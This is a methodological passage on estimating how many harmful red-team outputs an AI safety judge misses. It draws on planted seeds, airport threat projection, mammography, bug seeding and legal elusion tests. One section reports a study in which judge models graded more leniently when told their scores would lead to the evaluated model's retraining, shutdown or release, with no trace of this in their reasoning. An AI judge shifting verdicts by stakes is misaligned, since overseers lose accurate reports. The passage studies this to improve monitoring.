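Seeds can also affect how a judge grades the live outputs beside them in a batch. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 30 research proposals in a single prompt, in 200 random orders. It accepted 73.0% of the proposals that came just after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came just after an acceptance. A harm judge with the same tendency would be slightly less likely to flag a live failure that came just after a flagged seed.

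The simplest remedy is to grade one output per prompt. Xie and Alanwar calculate that this need not cost much more, because some providers charge a tenth of the usual price or less for instructions they have stored from an earlier request. A team that must use batches could put at most one seed in each, then regrade the seeded batches without their seeds.

Seeds should go through the exact prompt that the campaign uses, because covering many harm categories in one prompt may change the judge's recall. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model became more likely to answer "true" when one prompt contained several criteria. Its true positive rate rose and its true negative rate fell.

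### Whether a judge recognises a test

There seems to be no direct evidence on whether judge models recognise seeds and grade them differently. In the closest experiment, Gupta and colleagues told three judge models what would follow from their verdicts. Depending on the version, low scores would lead to the evaluated model being retrained, low scores would lead to it being shut down, or high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. The judges graded the same 1,520 responses in each version.

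Most of the changes were towards leniency. The largest was on ambiguous responses with some harmful content, where DeepSeek-R1-32B flagged 33.1% when no consequences were mentioned and 23.3% when it was told that high scores would lead to release. For overtly harmful responses the changes were smaller, at most about 5 points, and a few went the other way. A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's 4,560 chains of reasoning found no mention of the consequences, so reading a judge's reasoning might not reveal the effect.

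These judges were told about the stakes. A judge that instead guessed it was being tested might behave differently, perhaps even more strictly. But the experiment does show that a sentence in the instructions can change recall.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) found a similar effect with a different kind of warning. The judges used a reference record to find outdated clauses planted in documents, and they missed many when the record had gaps. When warned that the record was incomplete, or when it was given less authority, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of the clauses they had missed because of the gaps, but their false alarms also returned. Telling a judge that some outputs are tests may raise its recall for that run only, so the instructions should be the same as in an unseeded campaign.

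### How many seeds are enough

If a judge catches all m seeds and the seeds are independent, the 95% lower limit for its recall on failures of that kind is

0.05^(1/m)

| Seeds, all caught | 95% lower limit for recall |
|---|---|
| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

A judge that catches four seeds out of four could still miss half of all failures. When the judge misses some seeds, the lower limit on recall comes from the exact binomial interval. It is the recall at which the judge would have a 0.05 probability of catching at least as many seeds as it did.

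Supporting a claim of 95% recall takes 59 seeds if the judge catches them all, 93 if it misses one and 124 if it misses two.

In the running example, the developer hides 60 seeds among the 10,000 outputs from the target model, so seeds make up about 0.6% of the stream. The judge flags 48 of the seeds, so its estimated recall is 80%, with a one-sided 97.5% lower limit of about 68%. At the 95% level, the limit would be about 70%. The stricter level is useful when the recall limit will be combined with a separate limit on the rate of flagged failures, because each calculation can use half of the 5% allowance for error.

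The total can hide large differences between strata. Suppose the 60 seeds were divided equally among three attack types.

| Attack type | Seeds | Caught | Recall | 97.5% lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 20 | 20 | 100% | 83% |
| Role-play | 20 | 18 | 90% | 68% |
| Encoded text | 20 | 10 | 50% | 27% |
| All | 60 | 48 | 80% | 68% |

The overall figures apply only to failures with the same mix of attacks as the seeds. If 70% of the real failures came from encoded text and the rest were split equally between the other two types, the estimated recall would be 63.5%, which is below the lower limit for the original mix. The developer should also check the saved replies for the 12 missed seeds, which show whether the judge received the harmful text and labeled it safe or the software lost the text or the verdict. A software fault may be easy to fix, but the developer then needs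 to regrade the affected live outputs and test the repaired pipeline with new seeds.

Repeated runs and paraphrases add much less information than new failures. Ten paraphrases of each of six failures make 60 seeds, but if the judge treats all versions of a failure alike, only six of its verdicts are independent. A perfect score then gives a lower limit on recall of 61% instead of 95%.

Liu and Yang planted one flaw in each of 24 prediction models and had GPT-6 Astra audit each model three times. It found the flaw in 69 of the 72 runs. All three runs on each model gave the same result, an extreme case of correlation, so the 72 runs carried only as much information as 24. The 95% interval for the detection rate, based on 24 observations, is 80% to 99%. Treating the runs as independent would raise the lower end to about 88%.

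When the versions agree only some of the time, the effective number of seeds is between the two extremes, and the clustering correction Kaur uses gives a rough estimate. Using one version of each distinct failure is simpler. Paraphrases are still useful for testing whether a change of style makes the judge miss a failure, as it did in the JailbreakBench test by Eiras and colleagues.

### Experiments with planted items

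Published studies of seeding in live red-team grading are very rare. Two searches of arXiv preprints posted from June 2025 onwards found none that hid confirmed harmful outputs in a running campaign's grading stream and reported how many the judge caught. Companies may do this privately, and reports may exist elsewhere.

The closest published case is MagicSchool's. The company has 21 model judges that each look for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis. False alarms overwhelmed its analysts. A second model re-examined about 140,000 flags and failed to confirm 94% of them. The team softened the judges' instructions and, for most judges, required up to five repeated runs to agree before raising a flag. It used the 570 synthetic failures to check that the judges still caught serious problems.

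After the changes, every judge caught all of its synthetic failures. Each judge had between 12 and 79, so the lower limits of the two-sided 95% confidence intervals range from 73.5% to 95.4%. Rohlfs and colleagues call the result a check on severe cases, not an estimate of general recall. That caution is justified. The team ran the failures as a separate set and had used the same set to choose the judges' settings. The judges for the most serious failures had to catch every case to be accepted, so their perfect scores were guaranteed.

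Requiring several runs to agree could also reduce recall on subtle failures, and blatant examples would not reveal the loss. If a judge flags a subtle failure 90% of the time and its runs are independent, five runs will all flag it only 59% of the time. A blatant failure that the judge flags on every run would still meet the requirement.

In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted errors in academic papers. In *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) tested whether a model could recognise facts known to be present in a text. Detection rates varied widely across these two studies and the experiments by Liu and Yang and by Selvam and Ghosh.

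| Experiment | What the model had to detect | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Parekh and colleagues | Errors in academic papers | 25 of 180 (14%) |
| Selvam and Ghosh | False claims plainly repeated in answers | 1,025 of 1,212 verdicts (85%) |
| Liu and Yang | Flaws in clinical prediction models | 69 of 72 runs (96%) |
| Jeon and colleagues | Facts stated or implied in a text | 98.55% of 8,053 |

Parekh and colleagues planted 450 errors in 150 papers, three in each, and scored Gemini 3.0 Pro on 180 of them. The errors were misspellings, reversed claims and absurd phrases such as "dolphin choir". The model found 3 of 6 when it received one paper at a time, 18 of 30 in two small batches, and 4 of 144 in the large-batch test. In that test it also reported errors that were not in the papers, including a "telepathic squirrel", and gave page numbers for them. Counting the findings without matching them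 to the planted errors would have made the audit appear to work.

The paper attributes the collapse to batch size, but its figures make that doubtful. The large-batch test used six batches of eight papers, while one of the small batches had seven, and the model found 15 of the 21 errors in that batch. One extra paper seems unlikely to explain a fall from 71% to 3%. The model also had to fetch every paper from a web address, and Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that it may have failed to do so. In that case, the planted errors revealed a fault in the pipeline, as seeding is meant to do. Either way, each condition was run only once.

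The model also found some types of error more often than others. In the first two tests, it found 9 of 12 absurd phrases but only 6 of 12 misspellings and 6 of 12 reversed claims. The samples are small, but the difference fits the concern that using conspicuous seeds overstates recall.

Selvam and Ghosh show that a recall figure can depend heavily on what counts as a failure. Three models answered questions from passages containing planted falsehoods, then checked the answers against the original passages. They flagged 85% of the answers that plainly repeated the falsehood, but only 67% of those that gave both the false and the true version. Partly harmful outputs may be similarly hard for a safety judge to catch. The judges were no more lenient towards errors in their own answers, with a difference of 0.5 percentage points that was well within chance. This is mildly reassuring for teams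 whose seeds come from the same model as the judge, although factual errors are easier to check against a source than harm is. GPT-5.4, one of the three models that wrote and judged the answers, also labelled which answers had adopted the falsehood.

Liu and Yang's 96% comes from a well-blinded experiment, since the auditor did not know that anyone had planted flaws. However, the auditor's instructions described the three kinds of problem to look for, and all the planted flaws were of those kinds. A program written to look for the same three kinds found all 24. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how well the auditor finds unexpected kinds of flaw. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 that could be checked, 60% failed the test that Liu and Yang had set in advance, mostly because the effects were real but small.

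RedacBench has by far the most planted items and the highest detection rate. It measures how well language models remove sensitive information from documents, using GPT-4.1 mini to judge which facts a reader could still infer afterwards. To test this judge, Jeon and colleagues showed it the original documents with 8,053 facts known to be inferable from them. It missed 1.45%, or about 117. It also wrongly judged 2.62% of the facts to be inferable after the supporting evidence had been removed.

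With so many items, chance has little effect on the estimate, but the facts came from only 514 documents, so they are not fully independent. The judge's real task is also harder than the test. The 1.45% miss rate applies to facts in undisguised text, while in the benchmark the judge reads documents that a model has rewritten to hide the sensitive facts. Any that remain may be visible only through indirect hints.

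## Do seeded items predict detection of real ones?

Seeding assumes that a judge is as likely to catch a seed as to catch a natural failure of the same kind. Too few results on AI judges have been published to test this assumption, but airports, hospitals and software companies have hidden known items among unknown ones for decades. In a few cases, researchers have compared detection of the hidden items with detection of more realistic ones.

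### Projected threats at airports

Bombs and guns are so rare in passengers' bags that airports cannot use real cases to measure how well screeners detect them. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. When a screener suspects a threat and presses a button, the software immediately shows whether it had projected one. It also records each projected threat as a hit or a miss. At many airports, screeners whose hit rate is too low must retrain.

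Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software projected threats onto 2.9% of bags.

They first worked out how many projected threats it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. Their measure was reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from chance. They split each screener's results randomly into two halves and correlated the two hit rates across all screeners. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability grows as a test gets longer:

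r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test and r₂ is the reliability of a test k times as long. The formula fitted the airport's data well. About 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum for comparing groups. Buser and colleagues recommend 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, and reaching that level takes 1.7 times as many projected threats.

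The number of projected threats needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last. Hit rates had risen over the four years, so most screeners scored near the top and differed less from one another. They may have become better at the job or come to recognise the library of images.

The figure of 100 does not apply to a red team, because reliability describes how well scores rank people, while a team with a single judge needs to know that judge's recall. If the judge catches 80 of 100 seeds, the 95% lower confidence limit is about 72%, regardless of how other judges perform. Easy items are still a problem, because seeds that every judge catches can't be used to tell which judge is better.

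The airport also ran covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Buser and colleagues matched 1,184 of these tests with the same screeners' scores on projected threats from the surrounding months. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on projected threats had nearly 1.5 times the odds of catching a real item. Screeners caught 79% of the real items on average, so detection would be roughly 72% for a screener one standard deviation below the average score and 85% for a screener one standard deviation above it.

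Scores on projected threats helped identify the better screeners, but hit rates were lower on real items. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who scores 90% to detect 90% of actual threats. They also cite weaker evidence for the ranking from an earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues, which found a correlation of 0.31 between scores on projected threats and real items in one data set and none in another.

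The difficulty of the item mattered more than the screener's score. The coefficients in Buser and colleagues' model imply that a screener with an average score would catch about 82% of the guns in the easiest covert tests, 61% in the middle group and 35% in the hardest. The airport's quality-control team reassessed difficulty after each test, when it probably knew the outcome, so the real differences may be smaller. But with a gap that large, whoever chooses the items has a lot of control over the measured detection rate, in a seed set as well as in a covert test.

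Covert tests are also a form of seeding, because auditors choose the weapons and decide where to hide them, even though the weapons are real. The study therefore shows that detection of one kind of seeded item predicts detection of a more realistic kind, but the detection rate for bombs packed by terrorists is unknown.

Ranking judges by their seed scores is also riskier than ranking screeners that way. The screeners had similar training and looked for the same things, whereas AI judges differ in what they miss. WildGuard, for example, had the best recall on one test set and the worst on another.

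### Why projected threats are easier

One possible reason for the optimistic scores is that some projected threats look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images from an airport. In 17% of the images, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and in 15% it lay at an odd angle to the objects around it. At least one of these artefacts appeared in 24% of the images.

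Screeners also rated 26% of the images as unrealistic scenarios, with or without an artefact. In interviews, they gave the example of a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Problems of either kind affected 65% of the images in which the software had projected a weapon onto loose items in a tray, and 8% of those in which it had projected one onto a bag.

In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) then had 83 other screeners search the same images, mixed with threat-free ones. Weapons that seemed to pass through other objects were no easier to find. Screeners found weapons at odd angles about 6.5 percentage points more often, perhaps because the angle attracts attention before the screener has identified the object. About one image in six had a weapon at an odd angle, so removing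 this effect would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

The choice of bag made a much bigger difference. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the least complex bags, detection fell by about 10 percentage points. The 6.5-point estimate depends on a statistical model of existing images, since nobody varied the angles experimentally, but the two effects differ enough in size to suggest that the choice of bag is the main problem. The software projects many weapons where they are easy to see, whereas a smuggler would pick a cluttered bag.

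A red team can make the same mistake with perfectly formatted seeds if most of them are plain answers to plain requests, which are easy to spot, like guns on top of purses. The attacks that matter most may hide the harm, as the acrostic attacks did in the Chinese benchmark by Yang and colleagues. Removing traces that identify a seed is still worthwhile because, although artefacts had a small effect on people, a model may respond to patterns in text that people would miss.

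### Rare targets and human attention

Cancers are also rare in breast screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four for every 1,000 women screened in North America. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether this rarity makes radiologists miss cancers they would otherwise see.

Over nine months, 14 radiologists at an American hospital read 100 old mammograms that had been mixed into their routine work. Fifty showed cancer and 50 did not. Each mammogram had a fictitious name and went to one radiologist, who learned it was a test only when trying to file an abnormal report. No radiologist reported recognising a test case before then. The group missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%.

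Nine months after the last case, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single session of about three hours. In this session, half of the cases showed cancer, and the radiologists missed only 12% of them. All six caught the same seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic, and at least one of the six caught each of the other eight.

Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. When targets are rare, people need stronger evidence before they report one, and they stop searching sooner. False alarms should therefore fall as misses rise. In the mammogram experiment, the false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, though that difference could be due to chance.

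The setting changed along with the share of cancers, which weakens the comparison. The session involved no patients, and the radiologists knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. That is plausible, but radiologists may also read more carefully when they know researchers will score every answer.

Another experiment avoided this problem by changing the share of abnormal cases within the same kind of task. Cytologists, who examine cells for signs of disease, looked at photographs of cervical cells. Abnormal cells appeared in 2% or 5% of the photographs in one condition and 50% in the other. One group worked in Boston and the other in South Wales, and the two groups saw different photographs.

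| Reviewers | Missed when abnormal cases were rare | Missed when half were abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists (Evans and colleagues) | 30% | 12% |
| Cytologists in Boston | 30% | 17% |
| Cytologists in South Wales | 42% | 27% |

Researchers also seeded whole slides into cervical screening in a trial of PAPNET, a computer system that picked out parts of a slide for people to inspect. They hid 195 abnormal slides, all of which manual screening had originally passed as negative, among 20,000 that two earlier checks had found normal. When abnormal slides were about 1% of the total and one person inspected each slide, the reviewers recognised 44% of the seeds. When abnormal slides were 81% of the total and three people inspected each slide, 83% of the abnormal slides were recognised by at least one of them.

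The researchers attributed the improvement to "relative hyperalertness" in the reviewers. But three reviewers who each caught 44% independently would together catch 1 − 0.56³, or 82%, with no change in alertness. Real reviewers tend to miss the same slides, so the extra readings alone would probably have produced less than 82%. Alertness may account for the rest of the improvement, but the trial cannot separate the two effects.

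The prevalence effect complicates seeding because seeds make targets more common. Suppose the true failure rate in the running example is 0.03%, so the 10,000 outputs include about three real failures. Adding 60 seeds raises the harmful share of the stream to 63/10,060, or about 0.63%, 21 times the natural rate. Evans and colleagues raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to 1% and considered this change too small to matter. However, they compared 1% with 50%, so their study does not settle whether a change between two low rates affects detection.

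Airports raise the share on purpose to keep screeners alert. This may well help screeners find real weapons, but the measured hit rate then applies only while the projections continue. A red team with human graders can either use very few seeds and accept a less precise estimate, or keep seeding at a fixed rate in every campaign so that the measured recall applies to normal conditions.

Buser and colleagues warn that once screeners learn that the software projected no threat onto a bag, they may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. A red team can avoid this by waiting until the run is over to tell graders which outputs were seeds.

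The prevalence effect does not apply to a language model that grades each output in a fresh prompt, so a test set that is half harmful does not inflate the model's recall the way it may inflate a person's. The effect still applies to people who check a model judge's work, especially if they read long runs of outputs that are nearly all safe.

### Planted bugs

Software engineers have used planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain in a program. The method, known as Mills's method after the engineer Harlan Mills, follows from a single assumption. Suppose that a program has N real bugs, that somebody plants S more, and that testers find each bug, real or planted, with the same probability q. On average they will find q × S planted bugs and q × N real ones. If they actually find s planted and n real, then s/S estimates q, and dividing n by this estimate gives

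N ≈ (S / s) × n.

*Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking* (McConnell, 1997) gives an example in which a team plants 50 bugs, and testers find 31 of them along with 600 real ones. The estimated total is 50/31 × 600, or about 967 real bugs, which leaves about 367 undiscovered.

An estimate based on 50 planted bugs is imprecise. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, showed how to calculate correct confidence limits for the method. The calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement from a mixed population. If testers find s + n bugs from a total of S + N, and all bugs are equally easy to find, the probability that exactly s of them are planted is

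C(S, s) × C(N, n) / C(S + N, s + n).

The confidence limits are the values of N at which the observed number of planted bugs becomes improbably high or low. For McConnell's example, a 95% interval is roughly 800 to 1,300 real bugs.

Mills's formula isn't useful when people have confirmed no real failures, because n is then zero and the estimate is zero whatever share of the seeds the judge caught. A red team can still use s/S to estimate recall, but it needs an upper limit on the number of real failures instead of a point estimate.

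McConnell distrusts clean results and writes that with software defects, "no news is usually bad news". A colleague of his once added several hundred lines to a program, and they compiled without a single error. An instruction elsewhere in the file had switched the new code off, so the compiler had never processed it. After he moved the code, the usual errors appeared. A grading pipeline that drops outputs before they reach the judge can give the same false reassurance, and a planted error would expose either fault.

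Lloyd, Yip and Chan (1999), in *Estimating the Number of Faults*, explain why planted bugs are most useful when testers have found little. Without them, it is hard to tell from the data whether a short list of bugs means that the program has few or that the testers are poor at finding them. In their calculations, a few planted bugs greatly improved the estimate when testers had found only a small share of the real ones. Once testers had found about two-thirds, planting brought no gain, assuming every detection costs the same. A red-team result with no detected failures is therefore the kind of case where planting helps most.

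All of these calculations assume that planted and real bugs are equally easy to find, and there are good reasons to doubt it. McConnell recommends planting bugs across the whole product and at every level of severity, but also making each one by adding only one or two lines of code, so that the team can remove it safely. These recommendations conflict, because a real bug may come from a misunderstanding that runs through many files or from a check that nobody wrote, and you can't imitate either by adding a line or two.

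If real bugs in McConnell's example were half as easy to find as planted ones, the estimate would double to about 1,935. Lloyd and colleagues cite earlier work on estimators that correct for this difference when the ratio is known and constant. They also suggest grouping similar faults together, as strata do in a seeding experiment. Both remedies require information about real failures. An airport can get a rough ratio by comparing detection rates for projected threats and covert tests, but no comparable figure exists for AI judges.

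### Two reviewers and the failures that both miss

Capture–recapture avoids planting anything. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later check how many of a second catch have marks. In inspection work, two reviewers search the same material separately. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of failures that each finds and m the number that both find. If the reviewers work independently and all failures are equally easy to find, the second reviewer should find the same share of the first reviewer's failures as of all failures. That gives m/n₁ = n₂/N, and so

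N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

In McConnell's example, one group of testers reports 400 bugs, another reports 350, and 150 appear on both lists. Together they have found 600 different bugs, and the estimated total is 400 × 350 / 150, or 933.

The estimate of total failures is too low when both reviewers find the same failures easy. Suppose there are 100 failures, and each reviewer independently has a 90% chance of catching each of 60 easy ones and a 10% chance of catching each of 40 hard ones. On average, each finds 58 failures, and the two have 49 in common. The formula estimates the total as 58 × 58 / 49, or about 69. The reviewers have already found 67 between them, so the estimate implies that about two remain when there are really 33.

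*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2000) reports errors of this size in practice. The data came from experiments in which NASA software professionals inspected documents with 15 to 29 known defects. Across all possible pairs of inspectors, a version of the method that makes the same assumptions as the formula above gave a median estimate 45% below the true number. The median estimates from two other versions were 36% and 52% too low. A fourth version's median was closer, but some of its estimates were far too high. Briand and colleagues concluded that no version was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors.

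They also tried multiplying each estimate by a constant based on the errors in other documents. This reduced the average bias but increased the variance of the estimates, by a factor of two to four for pairs of inspectors.

Replacing the inspectors with two AI judges would not remove the problem, and judges trained on similar data may make it worse. In the Coin Flip audit, verdicts on some requests were nearly unanimous and usually wrong. Two judges that work very differently, such as a phrase search and a language model, may overlap less. If they tend to catch different failures, the formula overestimates the total. After a clean result, m is zero, so the formula gives no estimate.

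### Seeds that somebody has already found

The same problem affects seeds, and it is the central objection to using them to estimate recall. Every seed is a failure somebody has found or written, and the failures nobody has found may be harder to catch.

The size of the error depends on how the seeds came to light. Let q be the judge's chance of catching a particular failure and d the chance that an earlier detector found that failure and so made it available as a seed. The judge's true recall is the average of q over all failures. Its expected recall on the seeds is

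average of (d × q) / average of d = true recall + Cov(d, q) / average of d.

The covariance, Cov(d, q), is positive when failures that are easy for the earlier detector are also easy for the judge, and the seeds then overstate recall. The formula gives the following results for the 60 easy and 40 hard failures above when the earlier detector has the same strengths as the judge.

| Source of seeds | Measured recall |
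|---|---|
| Random sample of all failures | 58% |
| Failures that the earlier detector caught | 84% |
| Failures that the earlier detector missed | 21% |

The earlier detector may have missed a large share of the failures. *False Negative Results in Cervical Cancer Screening* reports that cytology, the examination of cell samples under a microscope, detects from around 30% to 87% of cases. A laboratory that seeded only the cases it had caught would leave out all the cases it had missed.

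One option is to use past misses as seeds. Some of the cancers in the mammogram experiment came from images that radiologists had read as normal a year or two before another scan revealed the disease. The PAPNET trial used only slides that manual screening had missed, which may help explain its low detection rate. A red team can likewise seed failures that its judge has missed.

Seeding with past misses overcorrects, however, as the 21% in the table shows. If a judge always gives the same verdict on the same text, its measured recall will be 0% on its past misses and 100% on its past catches, whatever its true recall. Mixing the two sets would give the right answer only if the proportions were right, and those depend on the recall that the team is trying to measure. Past misses are better suited to testing whether a new version of the judge has improved.

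Someone also has to discover a miss before it can be used as a seed. A missed cancer usually grows until a later scan or a symptom reveals it. When a judge passes a harmful output during a red-team campaign, no later harm reveals the miss, because no user ever acts on the output. The known misses are therefore the ones that a second check found, and failures that every available check misses never become seeds.

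Using a detector that has little in common with the judge reduces the covariance. If the traits that make a failure easy for the detector to find don't affect whether the judge catches it, the covariance is zero and the seeds give an unbiased estimate of recall. User reports come closer to this than another model's flags, but users are also more likely to notice blatant harm. Experts can also write seeds at several levels of difficulty, as the airport's auditors did with their covert tests. This shows the team how recall falls as the harm becomes harder to see, but not how hard the natural failures are to detect.

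If seeds are easier than natural failures, the judge's recall on natural failures is lower than its recall on seeds. This objection therefore weakens a good result much more than a bad one. In the running example, the judge caught only 10 of the 20 encoded-text seeds, so the developer has a problem with that attack even if the seeds were too easy. The overall figure of 80% is less reliable. Both it and its lower confidence limit of 68% may be too high, because the limit accounts for chance in which seeds the judge caught but not for a biased choice of seeds. More seeds from the same source would narrow the interval without correcting the bias.

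## Human re-review of outputs judged safe

Human re-review measures the judge's recall on failures that the target model actually produced, so it does not require assuming that hand-picked seeds resemble natural failures. Because failures are rare, however, a random sample of several hundred outputs that the judge called safe may contain only one missed failure, or none.

### The elusion test

Lawyers developed this check for searching documents. In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a company may have to search huge numbers of emails and files to find them. Oard and Webber (2013), in *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, explain that a court can punish a party for failing to hand over relevant documents, so lawyers aim for high recall. Reading everything costs too much, so they often read only the documents that software ranks as likely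 to be relevant. In an elusion test, they then read a random sample of the rest.

The elusion rate is the share of the discarded documents that are relevant. For a judge, it is the share of outputs judged safe that are in fact harmful:

elusion rate = FN / (FN + TN)

Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, note that this measure has mostly seen use in the law. A team that knows the elusion rate can estimate recall:

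recall = confirmed flags / (confirmed flags + elusion rate × outputs judged safe)

The second term in the denominator is the estimated number of harmful outputs that the judge missed.

A low elusion rate does not imply high recall. *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* (Dimm, 2017) shows that when relevant documents are rare, the elusion rate is roughly p × (1 − recall), where p is the share of all documents that are relevant. The rate can therefore be low because recall is high or because few documents are relevant. Judge A, the hypothetical judge that never flags anything, has zero recall, yet its elusion rate is 0.2% when 0.2% of outputs are harmful.

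ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, a guide for specialists in legal document search, compares two cases in which software has discarded 100,000 documents and reviewers find 5 relevant ones in a random sample of 383. The 95% interval for the elusion rate is about 0.4% to 3%, so the software missed between 400 and 3,000 relevant documents. Recall is between 91% and 99% if lawyers had already found 30,000 relevant documents, but between 57% and 91% if they had found only 4,000.

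Red-team campaigns usually find few failures. Suppose a judge grades 10,000 outputs and flags 50, and people confirm that all 50 are harmful. Reviewers then read 600 of the 9,950 outputs that the judge called safe and find one harmful output. The estimated elusion rate is 1/600, or 0.17%, which implies about 17 missed failures and a recall of 50/(50 + 17), or 75%. The exact 95% interval for the elusion rate runs from 0.004% to 0.93%, so the interval for recall runs from about 35% to 99%.

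| Harmful outputs found among 600 | Estimated misses | Estimated recall | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 45% to 100% |
| 1 | 17 | 75% | 35% to 99% |
| 2 | 33 | 60% | 30% to 93% |

A single borderline verdict can move the estimate by 15 or 25 percentage points. Dimm warns that people who read only discarded documents may shift their standard, and that this shift affects only one side of the calculation. For example, if reviewers become lenient after reading hundreds of refusals, they count fewer misses while the number of confirmed flags stays the same. Dimm prefers to sample from the whole collection. A red team can get some of the same protection by mixing flagged outputs into the re-review queue and hiding the judge's verdicts.

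### How many outputs to re-review

ACEDS recommends working backwards from the lowest acceptable recall. If 4,000 relevant documents were found and recall must be at least 75%, the software can have missed at most 1,333, or 1.33% of the 100,000 documents it discarded. ACEDS calculates that a sample of 1,078 discarded documents would be enough to show that recall meets this minimum if no more than 7 of them were relevant.

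The same calculation gives the red team a much larger relative burden. With 50 confirmed flags and a minimum recall of 75%, the judge can have missed at most 16 outputs, so the elusion rate must be below about 0.17%. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 1,800 re-reviewed outputs if none is harmful (by the rule of three) and about 2,800 if one is. In legal reviews that Oard and Webber cite, reviewers averaged about 25 documents an hour. At that speed, 1,800 outputs would take 72 hours.

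Even a good judge would often fail this test. If its true recall were 90%, the 9,950 outputs would still include five or six missed failures, and a sample of 1,800 would probably contain at least one. Dimm's formula, adapted to these figures, gives the judge only about a 30% chance of passing. Finding one harmful output in the sample is therefore weak evidence that recall is below 75%.

Dimm points out that if a team keeps sampling after a failure until the result looks better, each extra attempt raises the chance of accepting a search with low recall. He proposes a test in stages instead, with limits for accepting, rejecting or continuing that he calculated in advance so that the whole procedure has a known error rate.

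Lewis and colleagues describe a related mistake among lawyers, who often work down a ranked list of documents and stop as soon as estimated recall reaches a target. The estimate rises and falls by chance, so stopping at the first favourable value makes it too high on average. In a simple case with a target of 50% and a sample of ten relevant documents, actual recall at the stopping point averages only about 45%. A red team would make the same mistake if it lowered the judge's score threshold until recall on the re-reviewed sample reached a target, then reported that figure. The team should choose the threshold on one sample and measure recall on another.

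### Verification bias

Teams also go wrong by pooling the labels without weighting them. In the example, people labelled all 50 outputs that the judge flagged, but only 600, or 6%, of those it passed. They found 51 harmful outputs, 50 of which the judge had flagged, so its recall appears to be 98%. But most of the judge's misses are still among the outputs that nobody read. Weighting the labels to account for this gives the correct estimate of 75%.

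Medical researchers call this verification bias. Patients who test positive usually get a definitive test such as a biopsy, but few who test negative do. A study that counts only verified patients therefore leaves out most of the cases the first test missed. If nobody verifies any negatives, measured recall is always 100%. In the Coin Flip audit, people labelled only what one judge had flagged, so that judge's recall calculated from those labels would have been 100%.

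Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It takes the share of outputs with each verdict from the whole campaign, and takes the harmful share within each verdict from the labelled outputs:

recall = P(flagged) × P(harmful | flagged) / [P(flagged) × P(harmful | flagged) + P(safe) × P(harmful | safe)]

Here P(safe) is the share of outputs the judge called safe, and P(harmful | safe) is the elusion rate. In the example, 0.005 × 1 divided by (0.005 × 1 + 0.995 × 1/600) again gives 75%.

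The correction assumes that, among outputs with the same verdict, harmful ones are as likely to be chosen for human labeling as harmless ones. Random selection guarantees this. If reviewers instead browse the outputs judged safe and read whatever looks odd, they will find more failures per output read than they would in a random sample, and the corrected recall will be too low. The team can still choose outputs by a recorded feature, such as the attack type, as long as it selects randomly within each group and weights the groups correctly.

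### Reading suspicious outputs more often

A simple random sample consists mostly of plain refusals, which use up reviewers' time and reveal few misses. Stratified re-review divides the outputs judged safe into groups and samples the suspicious groups more heavily. A team might separate outputs that scored just below the judge's threshold, outputs from an attack on which the judge missed many seeds, outputs in languages the judge handles poorly, or outputs that a second judge flagged.

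Each harmful output that reviewers find then counts for more than one. If they read one in ten of a group, each find represents ten outputs, which is the inverse of its chance of selection. The estimated number of misses is

Σ Nₕ × xₕ / nₕ

where Nₕ is the number of outputs in group h, nₕ is the number that people read, and xₕ is the number they find to be harmful. Every group needs some reading, since a group that nobody samples contributes nothing to the total however many failures it contains.

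The best way to divide the reading follows from a rule usually credited to the statistician Jerzy Neyman. For a fixed total, the estimate varies least when

nₕ is proportional to Nₕ × √(pₕ(1 − pₕ))

where pₕ is the expected harmful share of group h. A group deserves more reading if it is large or if its outputs are hard to predict. (If some groups take longer to read, the team also divides by the square root of the cost per output.)

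Suppose the team splits the 9,950 outputs into three groups and has time to read 600.

| Group | Outputs | Expected harmful share | Expected misses | Best number to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by a second judge | 150 | 6% | 9 | 78 |
| Encoded text, flagged by neither judge | 800 | 0.5% | 4 | 125 |
| Everything else | 9,000 | 0.04% | 3.6 | 397 |

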